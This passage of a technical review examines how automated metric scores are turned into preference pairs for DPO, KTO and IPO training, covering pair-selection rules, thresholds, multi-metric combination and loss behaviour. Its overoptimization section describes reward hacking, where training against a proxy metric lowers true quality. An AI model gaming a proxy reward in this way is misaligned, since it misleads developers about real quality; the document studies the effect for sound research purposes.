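# Training on preferences made from automated metrics, and what the conversion hides

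## Background on preference training, metrics and overoptimization

In preference training, developers adjust a language model according to judgments about which of its outputs are better. People make these judgments in the best-known version, but developers also use programs to make them for code, translation, summaries and speech. To do this, they sample several outputs, called candidates, for the same prompt and score each one with a metric. A metric is any automated procedure that gives an output a number, from a unit test to a second language model that acts as judge. The higher-scoring output of a pair is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". This label is called a synthetic preference because no person compared the two outputs. It records which output scored higher but not the score gap, meaning how far apart the scores were.

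The methods that train on these labels come from research on human judgments, and they bring along its assumptions about how people choose.

### Training from human comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. Second, they sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. Third, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

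Fitting the reward model requires a rule that links numbers to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards a and b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), so people should pick A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

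Developers use the formula in reverse, collecting choices and looking for the rewards that make those choices most probable. A single comparison shows only which option was preferred, but many comparisons also show how much the rewards differ. A 73–27 split among people suggests a difference of about 1, and a 95–5 split suggests a difference of about 3. This works only if people disagree. A metric with fixed scores that labels the same pair a thousand times will pick the same option every time, whether the score gap is huge or tiny.

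Raising reward without limit causes problems because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. A coefficient, beta, sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety in the model's answers and keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

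RLHF is slow and awkward to run, since it needs several networks and fresh samples throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses algebra to remove the separate reward model. For any reward function, the model that best trades reward against the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times the exponential of the reward divided by beta. Rafailov and colleagues solved this relation for the reward, which equals beta times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers, so the shared term cancels. Developers can then fit the language model's probabilities directly to the preference labels, much as they would train an ordinary classifier.

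An output's implicit reward is beta times its log-ratio. With beta at 0.1, an output that is twice as probable as it was under the reference model has an implicit reward of about 0.07. The margin is the chosen output's implicit reward minus the rejected output's, and DPO training widens it.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single outputs marked desirable or undesirable, rather than on pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Training moves the log-ratio of a desirable output above a baseline and that of an undesirable output below it. The baseline estimates the KL divergence from the reference model, so crudely raising the probability of good outputs also raises the baseline and gains nothing. In experiments on models of 1 to 30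 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, although a mark on a single output is a weaker signal than a comparison. For feedback that arrives as scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested setting a threshold between desirable and undesirable and giving extreme scores more weight. Applying the threshold without the weights discards the magnitude of the scores.

### Metrics in place of people

Neither DPO nor KTO checks where its labels came from, so a developer can use either one with labels derived from a metric.

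Code has the simplest metric, which is whether a program passes a test suite. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, sampled eight candidate programs for each problem, ran them against the tests and kept at most one that passed and one that failed. They point out that when whole programs are labelled, one that fails only on a narrow edge case is marked undesirable along with all its correct parts. They therefore tested each function separately, which improved on ordinary KTO most clearly on the harder benchmarks.

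To score translations, developers can use neural networks that predict how human assessors would rate them. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, had two models translate English articles into Slovene and scored the results with one such network, CometKiwi. They made a preference pair only when the scores differed by more than 0.05, to avoid treating random error in the scores as a preference. About 55% of the final pairs came from these scores, and the rest came from simple rules, such as rejecting a translation in the wrong language.

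In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), selecting pairs with BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, gave noticeably worse results than selecting them with COMET, the metric family that includes CometKiwi. Those results were measured mainly with COMET-style metrics, which somewhat favors COMET, but human evaluation also supported the COMET-trained system.

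Measuring factual accuracy takes more steps. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, scored short biographies with FactScore, which uses one language model to split a biography into single claims and a smaller model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims with support. In every pair of biographies of the same person, they labelled the one with the higher score as preferred. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, combined two weaker metrics and discarded pairs on which the two favoured different summaries. They deliberately kept only the sign of each metric's score difference, because a difference of 0.1 on one scale has no fixed equivalent on the other.

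Speech enhancement, the removal of noise and echo from recordings, relies on predictors of listener ratings. In *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 cleaned versions of each recording and ranked them with UTMOS, a network that predicts the average rating listeners would give. They used the top four as chosen outputs and the bottom four as rejected ones. They then asked 20 volunteers to compare the trained model with its predecessor on 30 recordings. The trained model won on 23 of them and received 378 of the 600 votes. Because the volunteers had no part in labeling the data, their votes are better evidence of improvement than a rise in UTMOS, the score used to select the training examples. On the test set from which the 30 recordings came, UTMOS rose from 3.91 to 4.17, while measured similarity to the original speaker's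 voice, which UTMOS does not assess, fell from 0.691 to 0.667.

Cost is the most common reason for replacing human judgments with automated metrics. Tian and colleagues cite a study in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Their own experiment was modest, with a training set of 2,960 biographies, but at the same rates, checking the set by hand would have taken about 440 hours and cost nearly $12,000.

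Speed matters as much when training requires many candidates. Li and colleagues trained for only 400 steps, but each step used 128 examples with 32 candidates per example, so UTMOS had to score about 1.6 million clips.

Suitable people may also be hard to find. Vajda and colleagues found no existing preference data for English-to-Slovene translation and judged that hiring translators to produce some would be "slow and prohibitively expensive". Ye and colleagues criticize existing human labels because annotators form an overall impression and often overlook factual errors, even when their instructions mention them. A narrow metric can therefore track one particular quality better than general human preference does, but it may still not track preference itself.

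### Ranking by metric before DPO

The practice predates DPO and the current generation of language models. Translation systems around 2010 scored each candidate translation by a weighted sum of features, with weights that engineers had to tune. The dominant tuning method broke down beyond a few dozen features. Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, turned the task into classification. For each source sentence, they drew 5,000 pairs of candidates and compared them by BLEU+1, a version of BLEU that works on single sentences. They dropped pairs less than 0.05 apart and kept the 50 with the largest gaps. They then trained an off-the-shelf linear classifier on only the difference between the two candidates' features and the sign of the BLEU difference. The method performed about as well as its rivals and could handle thousands of features. The size of the BLEU difference determined which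 pairs entered the training data, but it was not given to the classifier. Vajda and colleagues did the same fourteen years later with a different metric and the same cutoff of 0.05.

Sequence likelihood calibration brought the idea to neural text generation. In *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) sampled candidate summaries from a fine-tuned model and ranked them by similarity to a reference summary, measured in the model's own internal representations. They then trained the model to make the more similar candidate of each pair more probable. They also tried a loss whose target difference in probability grew with the difference in similarity. The loss that ignored magnitude did slightly better, with an average ROUGE gain of 4.27% over the fine-tuned model, compared with 3.63%. This is early but weak evidence for dropping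 magnitude. ROUGE measures word overlap with the reference, so it cannot show whether readers would have noticed a difference.

A year later, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) observed in *SLiC-HF* that any ranking function could replace similarity to a reference, and they used human preferences instead. Researchers in this line of work thus used a metric before they used human preferences.

### Overoptimization

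A metric is a proxy for some quality that developers care about, and it never matches that quality exactly. Overoptimization occurs when further training against the proxy lowers the quality it was meant to measure. The exploits that cause this are called "reward hacking". Goodhart's law is the general adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The effect had been, in their words, "frequently observed, but not carefully measured", because measuring it reliably would have required a vast number of human labels. They replaced the human labelers with a large "gold" reward model, treated its scores as true quality, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized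 language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score during optimization, which rose at first and later fell. A KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier but did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from the starting model, though they thought this result might depend on their training settings.

The design is relevant to synthetic preferences because the gold model always preferred the output with the higher gold score, however small the difference, so the proxies learned from labels that did not record the size of the difference. Overoptimization still occurred. This result alone does not show whether the same happens with DPO, because the language models were trained on graded rewards from the proxies, not directly on the labels. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to DPO-style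 methods, which have no separate reward model.

Normally distributed random error alone does not explain the fall. Suppose a proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An output that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point above average in true quality, so a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues concluded that a decline in true quality requires noise with a different distribution or some other kind of error. Metric bias, a systematic error that favors a feature such as length regardless of quality, is a plausible cause.

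Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the limit set by the data by only about 9%, and a model that moves further from its reference than the data can support risks overoptimization. Their upper bound is the same whether the better output is always labelled as preferred or the labels vary at random according to the Bradley-Terry model. This suggests that leaving magnitude out of the labels need not reduce the achievable gain much. However, their analysis assumes labels derived from true quality, whereas labels derived from a metric include the metric's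 errors.

Does leaving out the size of the score difference limit overoptimization, or does it only make the damage harder to see? When a metric ranks two outputs wrongly, what happens to the error once the score is discarded and only the label remains? If no person compared the outputs, may developers call the resulting model aligned to human preference?

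## How automated scores become preference pairs

Developers often take the prompts for preference pairs from an existing collection such as UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000. For each prompt, they sample N candidate outputs with enough randomness that they differ. The metric scores each candidate, and developers use a selection rule to pick the chosen and rejected outputs. They drop the pair if its scores are equal, and otherwise store it without the scores.

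Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, sampled five candidates per prompt and scored them with ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model. They followed the conventional rule of taking the highest-scoring candidate as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. *BEACON* (2025) applied the same rule to 16 candidates and excluded a prompt only if all 16 scores were identical, so any difference, however small, produced a pair.

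Pass/fail metrics produce many more ties. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trained a model to judge from screenshots whether an action in a graphical interface had worked. It sampled five answers per input and paired those that gave the right verdict with those that gave the wrong one. Each input could supply two pairs, but 880 inputs yielded only 559 pairs, partly because some inputs had no usable right answer or no usable wrong one. The preference label also applies to each answer's explanation, although only the verdict was scored.

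The source of the candidates also matters. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compared two ways of applying DPO to the same 8-billion-parameter model. Training on fresh candidates from the model itself, scored by a language model, raised its result on the instruction-following test IFEval from 80.2 to 86.1, while training on pairs prepared beforehand resulted in 80.0.

### A worked example

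Suppose the candidates for prompt A score 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.30, and those for prompt B score 0.805, 0.800, 0.799 and 0.798. Pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest gives one pair per prompt. The score gap is 0.51 for A and 0.007 for B, but both records contain only a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. A's rejected output may be a failure, while B's may be as good as the chosen one.

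*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) states as a proposition that the DPO loss and its gradient depend on the scoring rule only through the pairs it produces. Two metrics that yield the same pairs therefore give the same training signal, however different their scores. The paper also found that a rule that is good at picking the best answer may be poor at building pairs. When a weighting of two scores that had worked best for picking a single answer was used to build training data, the resulting model reached only 0.571 and, contrary to an advance prediction, did not come within 0.04 of a rival rule. This is not very surprising, since picking an answer requires only the top candidate to be right, while a pair also depends on the bottom one.

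Some pipelines never produce a score gap. Chen and colleagues also had a language model compare candidates directly, with each winner facing the next candidate. Finding the best of five takes four comparisons if the judge's preferences are consistent and don't depend on which output it reads first. They report that these pairs improved DPO's win rate by 15% over pairs selected with ArmoRM. A 70-billion-parameter judge also produced better data than an 8-billion-parameter one, so some of the gain may come from a more capable judge rather than direct comparison.

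### Thresholds for KTO

For KTO, developers mark every output that scores above a threshold as desirable and the rest as undesirable. With a threshold of 0.5, prompt A supplies three desirable outputs and one undesirable output, and prompt B supplies four desirable ones. That seems reasonable if all of B's outputs are good, whereas pairing the best output against the worst would mark one of them as rejected.

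The labels depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.795, all four of prompt B's outputs are still desirable. At 0.7995, two of them become undesirable, so a shift of 0.0045 changes half of B's labels. Using each prompt's mean score as its threshold creates a different problem, because an output can be labeled undesirable even if it scores higher than a desirable output from another prompt. The means are 0.675 for A and 0.8005 for B, so A's output scoring 0.79 is desirable while B's output scoring 0.800 is undesirable.

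A good threshold is easiest to find when scores form two separate clusters. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) tested several methods on scores for faithfulness, meaning how well a source supports an answer. One method, which estimates the shape of the score distribution, worked reasonably well where the clusters were distinct and the required confidence was modest. It often missed stricter targets, and the paper links these misses to the many ambiguous scores around 0.5 in two of the datasets.

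A score threshold that works for one model may not work for another. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) converted scores from BLEURT, a learned text metric, into pass/fail ratings and found that the error rates depended on which systems had written the texts. Developers should therefore recheck a threshold before applying it to another model's outputs, and probably to the same model's outputs after training.

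### Choosing which candidates to pair

Three of prompt A's six possible pairs include the output with 0.30 and have gaps of about 0.5. The other three have gaps of 0.02 or less, so a random pair from A has an even chance of being nearly a tie. A minimum gap of 0.05 keeps A's three wide pairs and removes every pair from B. But those three pairs all reject the same output, and a few bad outputs can dominate a dataset this way. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore keeps the four widest eligible pairs per prompt but lets each output appear at most twice.

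In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) systematically compared rules for selecting pairs. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from each of four models, two based on Llama-3-8B and two on Mistral-7B, and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt they picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those nearest the mean and nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers allow 21 pairings, and the higher-scoring answer in each was always the chosen one. They trained a separate model with DPO for each pairing and each starting model, 84 in all. They evaluated these models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed competitor. Their main measure was the length-corrected win rate.

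In most cases, the most successful method paired the answer two standard deviations above the mean with the one two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.18%, compared with 45.23% for pairing the best of five answers with the worst and 23.75% before DPO. Small gaps worked poorly, with a win rate of 34.63% for pairing the answers two and one standard deviations above the mean. Still, none of the 84 models did worse than the model it started from.

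Best against worst failed to benefit from more candidates. The win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 45.23% with 5 candidates, 46.88% with 20, 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. The other results with 400 candidates suggest where the problem lies:

| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Lowest | 42.01 |
| Highest | Mean − 2 SD | 49.09 |
| Highest | Mean | 48.21 |
| Highest | Mean + 2 SD | 28.42 |
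| Mean + 2 SD | Lowest | 39.35 |
| Mean + 2 SD | Mean − 2 SD | 50.71 |

Most of the harm comes from rejecting the lowest-scoring answer. When the highest-scoring answer is the chosen one, rejecting an answer two standard deviations below the mean instead of the lowest adds seven points. Choosing a different answer while still rejecting the lowest doesn't help. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with one at the mean beats pairing it with the lowest by six points, so a wider gap isn't always better.

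Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, because pairing the best answer with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best win rate. They also argue that very wide score gaps flatten the DPO loss. But their derivation substitutes the metric's scores for DPO's implicit rewards, and the actual loss doesn't include those scores. The argument would also predict similar harm from the highest-scoring answers. Perhaps the worst of 400 answers is often obviously broken, so the model learns little from it about ordinary mistakes, though the experiments don't test this. Extreme scores are also more likely to contain metric error.

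They recommend rejecting the worst of five random candidates and choosing the best of all N. With this method, performance improved as N grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for one model at the end. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed scores it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below.

Rules based on standard deviations still produce a pair from a prompt like B, whose scores barely differ, because they measure distance relative to the spread of each prompt's own scores. With only four candidates, the rule that performed best for Xiao and colleagues picks the same pairs from A and B as pairing the best candidate with the worst.

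### Minimum gaps and minimum quality

A minimum gap does remove prompt B, but developers must choose its size. *COIG-P* (2025), which presents a Chinese preference dataset, tried a range of values on pairs from 1,000 prompts, using scores from language models. Results on the AlignBench benchmark generally rose until the minimum gap reached 2.0, then declined. Raising the minimum also leaves fewer pairs, so the decline may come from having less data rather than from the gaps being too wide.

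Two pairs with the same score gap can also differ in how useful they are for training. *AIR* (2025) found that pairs scoring 9 and 7 were more useful than pairs scoring 3 and 1. With the distribution of gaps held constant, training on pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 beat training on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.35 points overall. Without a minimum score for the chosen answer, "chosen" may mean only "less bad", which is a particular concern in safety training. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) therefore requires a minimum gap in risk scores and limits the chosen answer's risk.

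*DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read text from images, formed all ten pairs among five outputs for each image, which gave 237,260 candidate pairs. Among pairs where both outputs scored low, it favored those with a large gap between the scores, on the grounds that the model can still learn what to avoid even when the chosen output is imperfect.

Like the cutoffs of Hopkins and May and of Vajda and colleagues, all these filters restore some coarse information about the size of the score gap, through the choice of data rather than the loss. Among the pairs that remain, a gap of 0.051 and a gap of 0.51 still produce the same label. Because the filters remove near-ties, the data also contain no examples of two outputs that are about equally good.

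### Discounting irrelevant differences

Outputs with very different scores usually differ in other ways too, such as length, tone or layout, and DPO may reinforce any of these differences. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a measure that divides the score gap by the overall difference between the two outputs:

DCRM = (σ(g) − 0.5) / (d + p + 1)

Here g is the score gap, and σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) is the Bradley-Terry probability for that gap. The edit distance d is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) one must insert, delete or replace to turn one output into the other. The last term, p, is the absolute difference between the outputs' log-probabilities under the reference model.

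For small gaps, the numerator is about a quarter of the gap, so DCRM is roughly proportional to the score gap per unit of difference. A pair with a gap of 0.03 and a total difference of 200 therefore has nearly twice the DCRM of a pair with a gap of 0.04 and a total difference of 500. Once the gap exceeds about 5, the numerator hardly grows, so DCRM behaves differently for metrics with wide scales.

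Huang and Goyal then considered every possible pair of candidates and kept the one with the highest DCRM. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on its own answers, this reduced the average score gap by 15%, the edit distance by 18% and the difference in log-probability by 47%. The length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 22.80% with best-against-worst pairs to 24.77%. For Llama-2-7B the gain was negligible, from 22.36% to 22.41%. The score gap is still useful for choosing pairs, because when they ignored it and selected only for similarity, the Llama-2 result fell to 14.81%, not far above its 12.57% before training.

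Xiao and colleagues found that no pair type harmed the starting model, but their pairs came from a single model and always followed the metric's order. Huang and Goyal's experiments show that pairs built differently can do harm. In one of their datasets, the chosen answer always came from the stronger of two models, whatever the scores. Training on it lowered the win rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 14.15% to 10.31%. The two models' answers differed consistently in style, for instance in their use of emojis, and the trained model's answers reflected those differences.

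### Combining several metrics

Developers often want to improve several qualities and have a metric for each. If they add the raw scores, the metric with the widest spread has the most influence on the total. Suppose output X scores 0.9 on a metric that runs from 0 to 1 and 60 on a metric that runs from 0 to 100, while output Y scores 0.2 and 62. Y wins by 62.2 to 60.9, although it is far worse on the first metric and only slightly better on the second.

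A weight on the narrow metric can correct this, but finding the right weight is awkward. In this example, the label is the same for any weight below about 2.86 and reverses above it. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* gives the general rule that changing the weight leaves the training pairs the same until two candidates swap places in the ranking.

*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines metrics by majority vote instead of weighting them. It trains text-to-image models using four metrics that cover predicted human preference, fit to the prompt and visual appeal. Each metric counts as one vote for the image it scores higher, and the majority decides the label. With three metrics, for example, an image could win the vote two to one but lose on the raw sum if its losing margin is larger than its two winning margins combined.

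One study compared three ways of turning metric scores into preference labels, which were voting, adding raw scores, and adding scores after putting them on a common scale. On CLIP, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, the trained models beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 78.45% of cases with voting, 42.54% with rescaled scores and 31.65% with raw scores. On HPS, a predictor of human preference, voting and rescaling performed almost equally, at 85.19% and 84.28%. All four metrics in the evaluation had also been used to make the labels, so none of them provided an independent measure of the models.

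Tamboli and colleagues acknowledge that voting ignores the size of score differences, but they argue that this limits reward hacking because an extreme score on one metric still counts as one vote. A tiny advantage also counts as a full vote, however, so an output can win overall by leading narrowly on two metrics while failing badly on a third.

Another approach filters pairs by the ratio of their score gaps rather than the total size. *DreamBoothDPO* (2025) uses two metrics to personalize image generation, one for fit to the prompt and one for image similarity. Requiring a minimum gap in the combined score admitted pairs that improved one metric while severely harming the other, so the paper plots the two gaps as coordinates and keeps only pairs whose direction from the origin falls within a chosen range.

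Developers can also discard every pair on which the metrics disagree, as Ye and colleagues did for summaries, but this may remove most of the data. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes MCDPO, a method that keeps the conflicting pairs. It gives an image model a win, lose or tie mark for each of five judgments, one from a person and four from metrics. The model can then learn that an image won on appearance but lost on fit to the prompt. When users generate images, they set the marks to "win". To define ties, Jang and colleagues sorted each metric's scores into 100 bins and treated scores in the same bin as equal, which restores a little information about the size of score differences.

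With the same data budget, MCDPO had an average win rate of 81.1% over the original model across six metrics. Ordinary DPO reached 66.7%, and DPO trained only on conflict-free pairs, which meant discarding 82% of the data, reached 78.7%. Two of the six metrics, ImageReward and MPS, were not used to make the labels, so they are a better test. On ImageReward, MCDPO's win rate was 82.9% and filtered DPO's was 79.2%, but on MPS they were nearly equal, at 76.7% and 76.6%. MCDPO also did worse on CLIP than either version of DPO. Filtering alone therefore seems to provide most of the benefit over ordinary DPO, if developers can do without the discarded data.

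### Building pairs around a criterion

The methods so far sample outputs first and then look for useful differences. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the difference to be taught, stated as a criterion such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes prompts for which the criterion should matter, and several models answer them. A judge model given the criterion scores each answer for compliance from 1 to 10. The same model also scores each answer for general quality, using a separate prompt that omits the criterion.

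Wang and colleagues treat answers with compliance scores above 7 as satisfying the criterion and those with scores below 7 as violating it. They discard answers that score exactly 7. They then require the satisfying answers to have higher general quality on average, by between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. A smaller difference suggests that the criterion hardly matters for that prompt, and a larger one may mean that the comparison is trivial.

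For each remaining pair, they divide the compliance gap by the larger of the compliance and quality gaps, and keep the pair if the result is at least 0.6. A pair with a compliance gap of 4 and a quality gap of 5 passes with 0.8. A pair with gaps of 2 and 6 fails with 0.33, because most of its difference in quality probably comes from something other than the criterion. They rank the surviving pairs by this ratio times the quality gap, which equals the smaller of the two gaps, so a pair ranks highly only if both gaps are large.

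Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with criteria from Chinese statutes. The model's score on PLawBench, a test of legal practice, rose from 41.29 to 47.89. Selecting pairs with only the general judge gave 42.49, and with only the criterion judge 44.10. Random pairs without either judge reduced the score to 33.39. Wang and colleagues explain that fluent legal answers can apply the wrong statute or miss an exception, so random labels often mark the legally wrong answer as preferred.

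In general instruction following, training on 20,000 of these synthetic pairs gave a score of 35.00 on the strict version of IFBench, compared with 32.33 for 35,000 pairs labeled by people. Each result comes from a single training run, and the two judges may share biases because they use the same underlying model. The DPO training data records which response was preferred but not the criterion.

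## What DPO, IPO and KTO learn from labels without magnitude

A preference label gives only the order of two outputs. The loss function therefore determines how strongly each pair changes the model and when the change should stop. Both differ between DPO, KTO and a third method, identity preference optimization (IPO).

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Take a pair with chosen output c and rejected output r. Let π be an output's probability under the trained model and π_ref its probability under the reference model. The margin is then

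m = β log(π(c) / π_ref(c)) − β log(π(r) / π_ref(r))

and the DPO loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If the implicit rewards were the true rewards, the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded label would be σ(m), where m is the margin. The loss is 0.69 when m is 0, 0.31 when m is 1 and 0.05 when m is 3.

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. Rafailov and colleagues derived it as

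gradient = −β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(c) − ∇ log π(r)]

Moving along the bracketed term makes the chosen output more probable and the rejected one less probable. Gradient descent cancels the minus sign, and β scales every pair equally, so σ(−m) is the weight specific to each pair. This weight is the probability of the wrong order under the model's current implicit rewards, which is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at 0 and 0.05 at 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

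The metric's scores do not appear in the formula. At the start, the trained model equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. The best-against-worst pair from prompt A, with scores of 0.81 and 0.30, therefore starts with the same weight as the pair from prompt B, with scores of 0.805 and 0.798. After that, the weights depend only on how easily the model learns each pair. If A's rejected output is obviously broken, the pair's margin should widen quickly and its weight should fall. B's two outputs are hard to tell apart, so that pair's margin may stay near 0 and its weight near 0.5. The near-tie can then have more influence on each training step than the clear case.

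### Why a consistent metric leads to an unlimited margin

When people disagree about a pair, their labels pull in both directions. If a share p of them prefers output A, the pull toward A is proportional to p × σ(−m) and the pull toward B to (1 − p) × σ(m). The two balance at

m = log(p / (1 − p))

This is the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model infers from the same split. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general result that the margin that minimizes the loss is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when p is 1.

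A metric with fixed scores always ranks the same output higher, so p is 1 and no opposite labels push the margin back down. The loss keeps falling as the margin widens, to 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10, but it never reaches zero.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL penalty no longer restrains the model when the best margin is infinite. Beta is supposed to control how far the model moves from the reference. If the best margin is 3, the logarithm of the chosen-to-rejected probability ratio should change by 3/β, which is 30 when beta is 0.1 and 3 when beta is 1. But an infinite margin divided by beta is still infinite, so the rejected output's probability goes to zero at every setting of beta.

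A test of this used three outputs and three labels: a over b, b over c, and a over c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on a, however strong the penalty was.

The problem also affects human data. If 80% of people prefer one output but only one person labels the pair, the data show a preference of 100%. For human labels, though, this is a sampling error, and asking more people would correct it.

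In ordinary RLHF, a reward model trained on such labels should also drift toward infinite reward differences, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice it underfits and gives finite ones, which the KL penalty can counteract. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental safeguard. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the learned reward function as an important source of regularization.

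The argument assumes that training never stops and that the model can set the probability of every output separately. In practice, developers usually stop after a few passes over the data, and at a margin of 5 a pair's weight has already dropped to 0.007, so its margin grows very slowly. Outputs also share parameters, so if the metric orders many similar near-ties in opposite ways, the labels conflict much as labels from people who disagree would, and this keeps the margins finite. Still, the learning rate, the number of passes and the similarity of the outputs determine the final margin, and the score gap does not directly affect it.

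With beta at 0.1, a moderate margin of 5 requires the chosen-to-rejected probability ratio to grow by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so changing each token's probability by about 10% over 500 tokens is enough.

### A finite target in IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to keep the penalty effective when labels always agree. It replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

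loss = (m/β − 1/(2β))²

The loss is zero when the margin is exactly 1/2, so training widens smaller margins and narrows larger ones. The target multiplies the chosen-to-rejected ratio by e^5, or about 148, when beta is 0.1, but by only 1.6 when beta is 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the first is always preferred. DPO moves the first output's probability toward 1 for every beta. With IPO, beta still controls how far the model moves from the reference model. The optimal probability of the first output is σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.993 for a beta of 0.1, 0.62 for 1 and 0.51 for 10.

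However, IPO sets the same target for every pair, so its limit on how far the model moves doesn't depend on how much better the chosen output is. It would train the pairs from prompts A and B to the same margin of 1/2, although A's score gap is 73 times as large. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a uniform target strengthens the training signal for pairs whose true reward difference is small and weakens it for pairs whose true difference is large.

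When several pairs share outputs, the model can't give them all a margin of 1/2. If one output beats a second by 1/2 and the second beats a third by 1/2, the first must beat the third by 1. The best achievable margins follow from the objective that IPO's loss represents, which is an output's average win rate against outputs drawn from the sampling distribution, minus beta times the KL divergence. If a developer uses all six pairs from a prompt with four candidates, the candidates have win rates of 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The best margin between two candidates is the difference between their win rates, so every neighboring pair in the ranking gets a margin of 1/4.

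For prompt A, this means the drop from 0.81 to 0.80 counts as much as the drop from 0.79 to 0.30. Prompt B gets the same four values. Comparing more pairs therefore recovers the full ranking but not the differences between scores.

The same quantity appears in DPO. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) splits the DPO loss into a part that depends on the labels and a part that doesn't. The labels affect the loss only through each output's average win rate minus one half.

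A win rate also depends on the opponents. An output with a metric score of 0.80 wins most comparisons against weak candidates and loses most against strong ones. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the sampling distribution as part of what determines IPO's best model. For synthetic preferences, the training target therefore depends on the choice of candidates as well as the choice of metric.

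### KTO's reference point and saturating value

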